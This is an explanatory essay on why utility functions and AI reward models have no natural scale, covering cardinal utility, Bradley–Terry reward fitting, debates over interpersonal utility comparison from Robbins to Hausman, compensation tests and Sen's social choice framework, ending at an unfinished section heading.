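# Comparing reward functions when utility has no natural scale

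## What it means for a utility or a reward to have no natural scale

A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning larger numbers to the options they prefer. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe choice, and some also add utilities across people to judge which outcome is better for a group. The numbers are partly arbitrary, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten, or adding a hundred to each, leaves every preference unchanged. For some purposes, any renumbering that keeps the order will do. Utility has no natural scale in the sense that a person's preferences don't single out one version of the numbers as the right one.

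The reward functions that developers use to train AI systems also have no natural scale. A reward function gives a number to each step or output of a system, and training adjusts the system to increase those numbers. For many reward functions, people now compare pairs of outputs, and a program fits scores to their choices. The zero of those scores is arbitrary, and their unit depends on an assumption. This does little harm when a developer uses one function alone, but it matters when someone asks whether two reward functions really differ or adds up functions based on different people's judgments.

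### What preferences determine

A utility function u represents a person's preferences over a finite set of options if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the person finds B at least as good as A. Such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 1000. Any increasing transformation of a function that represents the preferences also represents them. Economists call this ordinal utility, because only the order of its values has meaning.

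Ordinal utility is enough for choosing among certain outcomes, but not for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but is encumbered. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains and is otherwise dry and free. If the utilities are 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered and 10 for free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6·2 + 0.4·8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Both functions rank the three outcomes identically, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which choice has the higher expected utility.

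Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found the extra information in preferences over lotteries. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4; if they have 1 and 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second function equals 4·u + 1, where u is the first. Replacing u by a·u + b, with a greater than 0, is called a positive affine transformation. It changes only the unit and the zero, so it preserves ratios of differences. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Utility for which such ratios have meaning is called cardinal utility.

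The construction assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from axioms about preferences over lotteries. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes that lottery worse. Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value represents them, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a > 0, changes no ranking of lotteries, because the new expected value is a times the expected value of u, plus b. No other transformation works, because once two options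 have their numbers, indifference to a lottery determines the number for every other option, as it did for the traveller.

Some people's preferences violate the axioms. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires 0.34·u(2400) to exceed 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0) and the second requires the reverse. The lottery method therefore gives no cardinal utility for someone who makes both choices and stands by them.

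### Scale types and meaningful statements

Utility is one of many measurements that have no natural scale. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and its nineteen members were still divided when they reported in 1940. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement. The kind depends on which changes can be made to the numbers while the scale still serves its purpose.

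Mineral hardness has an ordinal scale. Talc is rated 1 and topaz 8, which means only that topaz scratches talc, so 1 and 800 would work as well. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit has what Stevens called an interval scale, whose zero and unit are both arbitrary. A 20 °C day is not twice as warm as a 10 °C day, because in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees. But a rise from 20 to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). Length has a ratio scale, where zero means no length and only the unit is arbitrary, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in inches too.

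On this view, a statement about measured quantities is meaningful if no permitted change of numbers can turn it from true to false. Stevens applied this test to statistics. The item at the median of a group stays at the median under any change that preserves order, but the item at the mean is guaranteed to stay at the mean only if the scale is at least an interval scale. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking, call the same test an invariance condition, which requires a result to stay the same under every rescaling they regard as meaningless.

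Cardinal utility has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. If Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's on one such scale, it is so on all of them. But "Cardiff has a third more utility than Bangkok" is true only on some scales. It is true on the scale from 0 to 1, where Bangkok has 0.75 and Cardiff has 1, and false on the scale from 1 to 5, where they have 4 and 5.

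### Ann and Ben

The arbitrary unit becomes a real problem once there are two people. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between two options, A and B, and someone proposes picking the one with the larger total utility.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Total | **3** | 2 |
| Ben, multiplied by 3 | 0 | 3 |
| New total | 3 | **4** |

The first total favours A and the second favours B, although Ben prefers B in both versions and would accept and refuse exactly the same lotteries. Ann gains 2 from having A instead of B and Ben loses 1, so the total favours A when the multiplier on Ben's utilities is below 2 and B when it is above 2. Preferences alone do not determine the multiplier. The choice of zero does not affect the comparison here, since adding 50 to both of Ben's numbers raises the totals for A and B by 50 each.

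People with identical preferences need not share a utility scale. Two travellers can rank the three cities in the same order, and both be indifferent between Bangkok and the ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities. The entry on expected utility compares the mistake of equating Alice's utility of 10 with Bob's to treating an A in differential equations as equal to an A in basket weaving.

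A list of utilities also doesn't show whether a change in the numbers reflects a change in anyone's life. The numbers in Ben's row could triple because somebody adopted a smaller unit, or because B had come to matter three times as much to him. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives the example of two people whose well-being is 40 and 70 under one option and 50 and 50 under another. If everyone's well-being is halved and then the unit is halved too, all four numbers return to their original values, although both people are worse off. Morreau and Weymark conclude that a utility number without a stated scale is like a length without a unit, and that a theory of collective choice should include the scales along with the numbers. This would remove the ambiguity for anyone who knew the scales, but it would not show how Ben's scale relates to Ann's.

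### Rewards, returns and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. At each step, the system is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function R assigns that step a number R(s, a, s′). The return of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards after the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 1, 0 and 4 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.25·4 = 2. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state, and the goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

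Return is therefore a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility whose outcomes are entire courses of events. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that an agent's preferences over all lotteries of this kind determine the return up to a positive affine transformation, as the classical theorem would lead one to expect. They determine the reward function R less tightly, because different step-by-step rewards can add up to equivalent returns. R can still be multiplied by a positive constant, modified by potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without altering which policies are better, and changed in any way on steps that the system can never reach.

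Even when the zero of the return is arbitrary, the zero of each step's reward can matter if a task can end early. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, so no preference changes. In a task that can end early, a positive c favours longer courses of action. Let γ be 0.9, and compare finishing in one step for a reward of 5 with finishing in two steps for rewards of 0 and 5. The returns are 5 and 4.5. Adding 1 to the reward for every step taken changes them to 6 and 6.4, so the slower course now has the higher return.

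The setup is simpler for language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms. A prompt x is a user's request or the conversation so far, a response y is what the model writes back, and the policy is the language model itself, which gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Annotators are people who compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model is a neural network that learns from those marks to give each pair of prompt and response a score r(x, y). Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

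### What pairwise choices reveal

Fitting scores to choices takes an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator picks y over y′ as

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Conversely, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so if annotators choose y over y′ 73 per cent of the time, y scores 1 higher.

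Only differences enter the formula, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. Statisticians have to break the tie by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) studies a general class of such conventions, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses a common one, that all the scores sum to zero. Reward models need one such constant for every prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Add 100 to every response to a request for a recipe and nothing to any response to a question about tax, and the fit to the data is exactly as good as before. If the recipe then scores 107 and the tax answer 5, the choices provide no ground for thinking the recipe the better piece of work. A trained network will return some definite number for each, but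 that part of the number comes from the network's design and training and not from anything an annotator expressed. (Even within a prompt, the comparisons have to link all the responses. If two groups of responses never meet, each group has a free constant of its own.)

The unit comes instead from an assumption about noise in annotators' judgments. The Bradley–Terry model can be derived by supposing that an annotator compares the true scores with some random error, and that the error in the difference follows a logistic distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model this way and states the extra premise that the noise's scale parameter, its spread, must equal 1. If the spread were s, the probability would be σ(score difference / s), so doubling both the scores and s would change no prediction. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits weights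 on several rewards to a person's choices, has the same ambiguity between the weights and a choice temperature, and removes it by making the weights sum to 1. With the spread set to 1, the unit of reward is the gap at which annotators choose the better response 73 per cent of the time. The model then identifies rewards up to an additive constant for each prompt, whereas cardinal utility leaves the unit free as well. The unit is fixed only by the assumption about noise, which includes the assumption that all annotators are equally noisy.

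Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons would reveal less than comparisons with logistic noise. An annotator who never errs picks the better response every time, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the data contain only an order. Logistic noise makes close calls less reliable than easy ones, so the rate of disagreement carries cardinal information about how much better one response is. Skalse and colleagues add that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

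The size of a reward gap also depends on that choice of noise. Suppose annotators prefer the better response 73 per cent of the time in one pair and 98.2 per cent of the time in another. The second gap is 4 times the first with logistic noise, but about 3.4 times with normally distributed noise, which is an equally natural assumption. Data could in principle show which assumption fits better. If y beats y′ in 73 per cent of choices and y′ beats y″ in 73 per cent, then y should beat y″ in 88 per cent under logistic noise and 89 per cent under normal noise. Detecting that difference would take thousands of judgments on the same few responses, and preference datasets seldom have more than a handful per pair. The data therefore support the order of the scores more firmly than the ratios between their differences.

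Bradley–Terry scores are also a different kind of cardinal utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because they come from how consistently people choose rather than from the risks a person would accept. Someone might pick one response over another every time and still think the difference trivial. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which treats the scores as if they came from choices between lotteries, but annotators are not usually asked about lotteries.

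### Three questions about two or more functions

The arbitrariness of scale bears on three different questions, and they need different amounts of information.

One question is whether two functions express the same preferences. For the travellers, this has a definite answer. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 agree with utilities of 1, 4 and 5 about every lottery. Utilities of 0, 1/4 and 1 put the cities in the same order as those two but disagree with them about many lotteries. Answering the question requires knowing which transformations leave preferences unchanged, then checking whether one of them turns the first function into the second. The procedure is the same for rewards, but the list of transformations is longer because it includes potential shaping.

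One way to measure how much two utility functions differ is to rescale each by a fixed rule before comparing them, for instance so that its values run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, the difference between Ann's utilities and Ben's would change whenever Ben's unit did. With it, Ann's utilities for A and B become 1 and 0, Ben's become 0 and 1, and the two functions are as far apart as they can be, whatever units they started in. The rule is a convention, and another rule might give a different distance. The distance measures only how far their preferences disagree, so it does not require assuming that Ann's 1 and Ben's 1 stand for equal amounts of anything.

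Combining several functions into one ranking is a harder question. Adding Ann's and Ben's rescaled utilities gives a 1 to 1 tie between A and B, whereas the original numbers favoured A and the tripled ones favoured B. Anyone who defends the tie as fair has to assume that Ann would gain as much from A as Ben would lose. That assumption is an interpersonal comparison, which relates one person's utility levels or differences to another's, and neither Ann's preferences nor Ben's contain it. Of the three questions, only this one requires such comparisons, and economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether anyone can make them.

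## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Most English economists of the 1920s assumed that one person's utility could be compared with another's, and some used the assumption to argue for taxing the rich to help the poor. They started from diminishing marginal utility, the principle that the more of anything a person has, the less an extra unit is worth to them. They inferred that an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total utility as long as the transfer doesn't shrink production. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *Significance of Economic Science*, replied that this doesn't follow, because the principle only compares what a tenth pound and a thousandth pound are worth to the same person, and doesn't imply anything about what a pound is worth to one person compared with another.

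### Robbins's argument

Robbins began by pointing out that economists can explain a purchase without knowing whether the buyer or the seller gets more satisfaction from it. If someone buys a loaf for sixpence, the buyer prefers the loaf to whatever else sixpence would buy, and the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf. Those two preferences explain the purchase. Economists can infer how each person ranks the options from that person's choices, and can build a complete theory of exchange on those rankings alone.

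His next premise is that evidence can settle disagreements about one person's preferences but not about how two people's satisfactions compare. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A, or offer A both and see which A chooses. But suppose they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither A nor B can see into the other's mind by introspection.

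Robbins concluded that any comparison of two people's satisfaction contains an element of convention, which makes it "essentially normative" and puts it outside science. He admitted that people make such comparisons all the time, but thought their assumptions were conventions because they varied so much between times and places. When Western democracies set taxes, they assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. A visitor from another civilisation might insist that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call his claim hateful, but we couldn't show that it was false or that the assumption of equality was true.

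Robbins wanted economists to state the assumption behind their comparisons openly: *if* people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, then the transfer raises the total. Many readers took his position as a ban on comparisons. But his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, called the practical side of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod, who had defended comparisons, "very slender". In the same comment, Robbins called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations that don't treat people as equals are, in most cases, "morally revolting". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the comment at length.

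### How well the premises hold

A person's choices between lotteries reveal cardinal utility, not just a ranking. They don't let us compare utility between people, because each person's unit is still arbitrary. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, considers increasingly rich evidence, from rankings to lottery choices to bodily signs such as heartbeat and neural activity, and argues that even the richest evidence doesn't determine a comparison.

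Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, raises a different objection, that orderings give far too little information to base a decision on. He imagines being in charge of five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x to y and one of whom prefers y to x. Knowing only this, he would pick x. Then a messenger adds that under x the four would choose from 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth has a fatal illness that doctors would treat only under y. No child's ranking has changed, but Pearce now wants y, and so would nearly everyone. The example shows that a decent decision takes more than orderings, which Robbins never denied, but it leaves open whether anyone could test the extra judgment.

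The premise about introspection is true, but it applies to everything about other minds, including whether they exist. Pearce makes this point against the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that an assumption is meaningless unless it restricts the data. By that standard, it would be meaningless to ask whether the subject of an experiment has feelings or only behaves as if they did. If economists accept, by analogy with themselves, that other people feel pain, it isn't obvious why they can't extend the analogy to how much pain others feel.

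The analogy is weaker for amounts, though. The nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons pointed out that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody would discover it if the ratio were the same in all directions. List accepts this but argues that comparison is still possible. He likens the problem to translation, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A foreign speaker says "Gavagai!" whenever an English speaker would say "Rabbit!". The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and no observation would show which, but long-standing conventions give translators a good reason to choose "rabbit". Economists could likewise stipulate that some observable sign goes with the same utility in everyone, which would allow comparisons. But someone who believed in the thousandfold difference could reject that stipulation without contradicting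 any data.

Narens and Luce (1983) argue that people can come to agree in everyday life on whose preference is stronger, but that this agreement doesn't show the strengths are really comparable.

The weakest step in Robbins's argument is the last, which infers that comparisons between people are value judgments because nobody can test them. Someone who claims that Ann suffers more than Ben may be unable to prove it, but hasn't yet claimed that anyone should do anything about it. Robbins himself insisted that facts about satisfaction are separate from judgments about duty, since even proof that a policy increased total satisfaction wouldn't show that anyone ought to adopt it. A weaker version of his conclusion is correct, which is that every comparison relies on an assumption that choices and measurements don't establish, and that an economist who makes a comparison should state that assumption.

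### Welfare economics without comparisons

Economists who accepted Robbins's argument needed another way to call a policy an improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so economists can identify one using only each person's own ranking of the outcomes. According to *Welfare Economics*, the focus on this idea is an important reason why many modern economists think they can do without comparisons between people. But almost every real policy harms someone, and Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* points out that even the classical argument for free trade fails the test. John Hicks feared that such caution would be "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science".

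In 1939 Hicks announced that alternative foundations were available, and credited his colleague Nicholas Kaldor with a way around one of the difficulties. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and threatened landlords' rents. The government could have taxed the people who gained, covered the landlords' losses, and still left the gainers better off. Kaldor thought this possibility was enough for an economist to recommend repeal, and that politicians should decide whether to pay the landlords. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, stresses that these potential payments are in goods or money, not utility, so the test seems to avoid interpersonal comparison altogether.

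Tibor Scitovsky found a problem with the compensation test in 1941. Suppose Ann and Ben consume only bread and wine. Both want more of each, and both prefer one loaf and one bottle to two loaves or two bottles. A reform shifts production from bread to wine.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 2 loaves | 1 bottle |
| After the reform | 1 loaf | 2 bottles |
| After the reform, if Ben gave Ann a bottle | 1 loaf, 1 bottle | 1 bottle |
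| Before the reform, if Ann gave Ben a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 1 bottle |

The reform takes a loaf from Ann and gives Ben a bottle. If he gave her the bottle, he would be exactly where he started, and she would have a loaf and a bottle, which she prefers to her original two loaves. So the reform passes. Now suppose it goes ahead without compensation and someone proposes to repeal it. Repeal would give Ann a loaf and take a bottle from Ben. If she gave him the loaf, she would be no worse off than under the reform, and he would have a loaf and a bottle, which he prefers to two bottles. So repeal passes as well. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that lawyers and philosophers have used this possibility to question cost–benefit analysis as a whole.

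The reversal happens because the test compares a hypothetical division of one economy's goods with the actual division of the other's. One economy has an extra loaf and the other an extra bottle, so neither simply produces more. Which total looks larger depends on who holds what at the start.

Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction but still requires a judgment about distribution. A policy that gives a rich person £1,000 and costs a poor person £900 passes, because the rich person could hand over £900 and keep £100. Reversing it fails, because the poor person would gain only £900 and couldn't cover the rich person's £1,000 loss. If the rich person actually pays the £900, the result is a Pareto improvement and needs no further test. If not, calling the result better means judging that the rich person's gain outweighs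 the poor person's loss. David Friedman, in *Utility*, writes that hypothetical compensation requires the same comparison as adding up gains and losses directly, and "just makes the fact less obvious".

Hicks later argued that if a society applied the test consistently, almost everyone would probably end up better off in the long run. His reply depends on a prediction about who gains and loses over many policies, and that prediction fails wherever the same people keep losing.

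### The missing "outside thing"

In 1957, the mathematicians R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described comparing people's utilities as a measurement problem. They remarked that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people can both measure to find out how their units are related (quoted in Caradonna and Raines, 2026, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*). Two thermometers, by contrast, can both be placed in melting ice and then in boiling water. If one reads 0 and 100 and the other reads 32 and 212, we can convert any reading on one into a reading on the other.

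For Ann and Ben, the equivalent would be a change that matters equally to both. If it raises Ann's utility by 3 and Ben's by 1, we need to multiply his numbers by 3, and B then has the larger total in their earlier choice between A and B. This would give unit comparability, which means we can compare gains and losses between people but not levels. Level comparability, which means we can say who is better off but not by how much, requires situations in which the two are equally well off. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the next section explains, assumes that neither kind of comparison is possible.

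It's hard to find a reason to think that something two people share is worth the same to each of them. This applies to the money they both use, the worst fate each can imagine, and the limit to what each can perceive.

### Similar people and extended preferences

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that the similarity between people provides such a reason. Ann and Ben want different things because their biology, upbringing and experience differ, but the same psychological laws presumably connect these causes to preferences in both of them. If so, one function V(r, x) could give the utility of anyone with characteristics r in situation x. Ann's utility would be V(r_Ann, x) and Ben's would be V(r_Ben, x), and both would be on the same scale because they come from the same function.

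V represents what philosophers call extended preferences, which are preferences over being a given person in a given situation. An observer might prefer being Ann with a broken leg to being Ben with a broken violin. Harsanyi thought that an observer who knew enough about both people would imagine having each one's circumstances and tastes, and that all such observers would agree.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, doubts that the laws can make one person's utility comparable with another's. They might describe which upbringing produces which preferences, but the comparison needs laws that connect a person's preferences and circumstances to an impersonal measure of how well the world satisfies those preferences. Multiplying V(r_Ben, x) by 3 for every x gives a function that predicts exactly the same choices by Ben, so no study of his choices could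 give a reason to prefer the original.

People's actual preferences about whom they would rather be can't be the basis for comparing utilities either. Someone might prefer to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill is nobler, even if Ira is better off. And someone who prefers to be Ira because his life seems better must already have compared how well off the two are to form that preference.

Similarity is a more convincing basis for comparing utility when people are much alike. If Ann and Ben make the same choices and respond in the same ways, the simplest assumption is that their feelings are equally strong, and there is no reason to think one person's are a thousand times stronger. But disputed comparisons are often between people who differ greatly, and similarity is a much weaker guide in those cases.

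### Comparing how far preferences are satisfied

Hausman mainly argues against the theory that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, where a preference is satisfied if the world is as the person wants it, whatever the person feels. On this theory, comparing Ira's well-being with Jill's means comparing his position in his preference ranking with her position in hers. With ordinal utility, that is nearly impossible. Two people at the top of their rankings are equally well off, as are two at the bottom, but nothing makes one person's intermediate position higher than another's. Counting the options below each person doesn't help, because anyone can split one option into several by describing it more finely. If lotteries count as options, infinitely many options also lie above and below every intermediate position.

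Hausman argues that if utility is cardinal and has a highest and a lowest value, the only correct way to compare people is the zero–one rule, which gives each person's best outcome 1 and their worst outcome 0. Other writers had defended this rule as fair, but his argument doesn't depend on fairness. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their scales, neither has any preference satisfied, so on a preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, neither can be worse off than the other. Each scale covers everything the person has conceived of, not just the options in a particular decision.

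Oddly, the zero–one rule can lower a person's score when nothing in her life has become worse. Suppose Jill's life is at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, so her score is 0.8. If she then reads a novel and conceives of a bliss that she would place at 20, her score falls to 0.4. Hausman concludes that well-being isn't preference satisfaction, because morality requires comparisons between people and this theory allows only implausible ones. In a 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argued that Hausman's case for the zero–one rule fails. She added that if a theory of well-being must yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories face problems too.

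### Just noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest noticeable increments of pleasure as equal for everyone. People can't perceive very small differences. Someone who likes sweet coffee can't taste one extra grain of sugar and will be indifferent to it, though enough grains add up to a clear preference. Indifference is therefore not transitive, contrary to the standard axioms. In the simplest model, a person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ. Multiplying u by 10 also multiplies δ by 10, so the number of thresholds between two options, (u(x) − u(y))/δ, is the same on every scale. If choosing A over B would move Ann up by 6 thresholds and Ben down by 9, B is better by Edgeworth's rule.

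The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1975 for weighting these steps equally. His axiom is roughly that a change is good for society if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. If Ann gains one noticeable step and Ben loses slightly less than one, only Ann has a preference, so the change is good. The same holds with their roles reversed, so one step of hers must weigh as much as one step of his. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa reached a similar result in 2019, a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to their threshold. Ng (1997) defended happiness, cardinal utility and interpersonal comparison against what he saw as a strong bias among modern economists.

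Counting noticeable steps gives more weight to people with finer perception, whether or not they feel more strongly. A wine taster might notice 40 steps in quality between the worst bottle and the best, while a friend notices only 5. The taster's preference would then count eight times as much, even if both cared equally about getting the best bottle. Ng's axiom builds in this result by allowing society to ignore any loss the loser can't notice, however coarse the loser's perception is.

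The Bradley–Terry model measures the difference between two options' rewards by how consistently an annotator chooses one over the other. A developer who fits separate scores to each annotator and adds them up therefore gives more weight to the annotators who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more.

### Money

Cost–benefit analysis uses money as an outside standard for comparing people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines describe a case where this works. If each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus some function of their other goods, an extra £t raises everyone's utility by exactly t, whatever they had before. More generally, they call utilities comparable if some family of changes, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, raises everyone's utility by t from every starting point where the change is feasible. They don't claim that such utilities measure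 what people feel. The same preferences can also be compatible with several common units, which generally lead to different social rankings, and choosing a unit takes further economic or moral argument.

An extra pound plausibly matters more to someone who has less money. Suppose that Ann, who earns £100,000, would pay £300 to keep a road away from her house, and Ben, who earns £10,000, would pay £100 to keep it away from his. In money, Ann has three times as much at stake. If both get utility equal to the logarithm of their income, then paying £300 would lower her utility by about 0.003 and paying £100 would lower his by about 0.010, so Ben has more than three times as much at stake. The second calculation assumes that Ann and Ben have the same utility function on the same scale, which Robbins said nobody could prove.

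Economists also use money-metric utility, the income a person would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as they are now. It puts everyone's utility in pounds, but doesn't make a pound equally valuable to everyone. Caradonna and Raines construct an example in which adding up money-metric utilities ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding up utilities with a common unit. They note that Samuelson called such sums a "perversion". Glick and Lozada find a related confusion among scholars of law and economics, who usually claim to follow Kaldor and Hicks's compensation test but in fact rely on consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have paid above the price. Glick and Lozada consider consumer surplus an even worse measure than the compensation test.

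### Comparison as an ethical judgment

The economist Peter Hammond, who surveyed the subject in 1991, accepted that comparisons express ethical values and thought that economists should make them anyway. On this view, an official who counts a pound to Ben as three pounds to Ann is stating how to trade off their interests, not reporting a measurement. A scheme that gives Ann £100 and costs Ben £40 then fails, because Ben's loss counts as 3 × £40 = £120, which is more than Ann's gain. Anyone who disagrees can see the 3 and argue for a different number, which is harder when the weight is implicit in a compensation test or a sum of money. Robbins took a similar position in 1938.

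But if "Ben gains more" only means that Ben's gain should count for more, it can't also be the reason for favouring him. A utilitarian wants to help Ben *because* he gains more, and Hammond's approach seems to remove that explanation. The approach also means that the visitor in Robbins's example, who counts his own caste tenfold, has made the same kind of judgment as someone who counts everyone equally, so the objection to him has to be a moral one.

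List suggests that ethical judgments can supply fixed points for a scale if people treat certain states of affairs as equally significant for everyone. They might agree, for example, to assign one level of utility to starvation and another to a healthy, comfortable life. For cardinal utilities, those two points would fix the zero and the unit, as ice and boiling water do for thermometers. People who cannot agree on how much Ann's taste in wine matters might still agree on these two points, though they would have to set aside the possibility that starvation is worse for some people than for others.

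## Which ways of combining utilities survive which rescalings

People who disagree about whether we can compare Ann's utility with Ben's can still agree on what follows from each answer. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen introduced a framework for working this out. Over the next decade, he and others used it to find the rules for combining utilities that give the same ranking after every rescaling they regarded as meaningless. Very few rules qualify, and which ones depends on whether gains, levels, both or neither can be compared between people.

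### Sen's framework and Arrow's conditions

A social welfare functional is a rule that takes a list of utility functions, one for each person, and returns a single ranking of the options. The ranking has to be complete and transitive, like a rational individual's. The utilitarian functional ranks options by the sum of everyone's utilities, and maximin ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) describes the user of such a rule as a planner or ethical observer who judges outcomes, rather than a committee that takes votes. Each utility function represents a person's utility "as the planner sees it".

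Sen was generalising the work of Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 framework took only people's rankings as inputs. Majority voting shows why rankings are hard to combine. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so voting yields no ranking (Roberts 2006, *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*). Other voting rules avoid this cycle but have other faults, and Arrow asked whether any rule could meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

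All four conditions carry over to Sen's framework. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to give a ranking for every possible list of utility functions. The Pareto condition requires it to rank x above y whenever everyone gets more utility from x. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of x and y to depend only on people's utilities for x and y. Non-dictatorship requires that no single person's preferences always determine the group's ranking.

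The sum and maximin satisfy all four conditions. They can because independence is weaker here than in Arrow's framework, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999). Arrow let the social ranking of x and y depend only on how people rank the two, whereas Sen's version lets it also depend on their utility numbers for x and y. The impossibility returns only if we assume that some of the information in those numbers is meaningless.

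Independence, unrestricted domain and Pareto indifference (the condition that two options tie if everyone has the same utility from both) together imply that the ranking of options depends only on their utilities. If one option with utilities of 3 for Ann and 0 for Ben ranks above another with 1 for each, then any option with (3, 0) ranks above any option with (1, 1). A social welfare functional therefore reduces to a ranking of lists of numbers, which makes rules easy to test. But this also means the theorems don't cover the view that a broken promise counts against an option whatever its effect on anyone's utility.

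### Five invariance conditions

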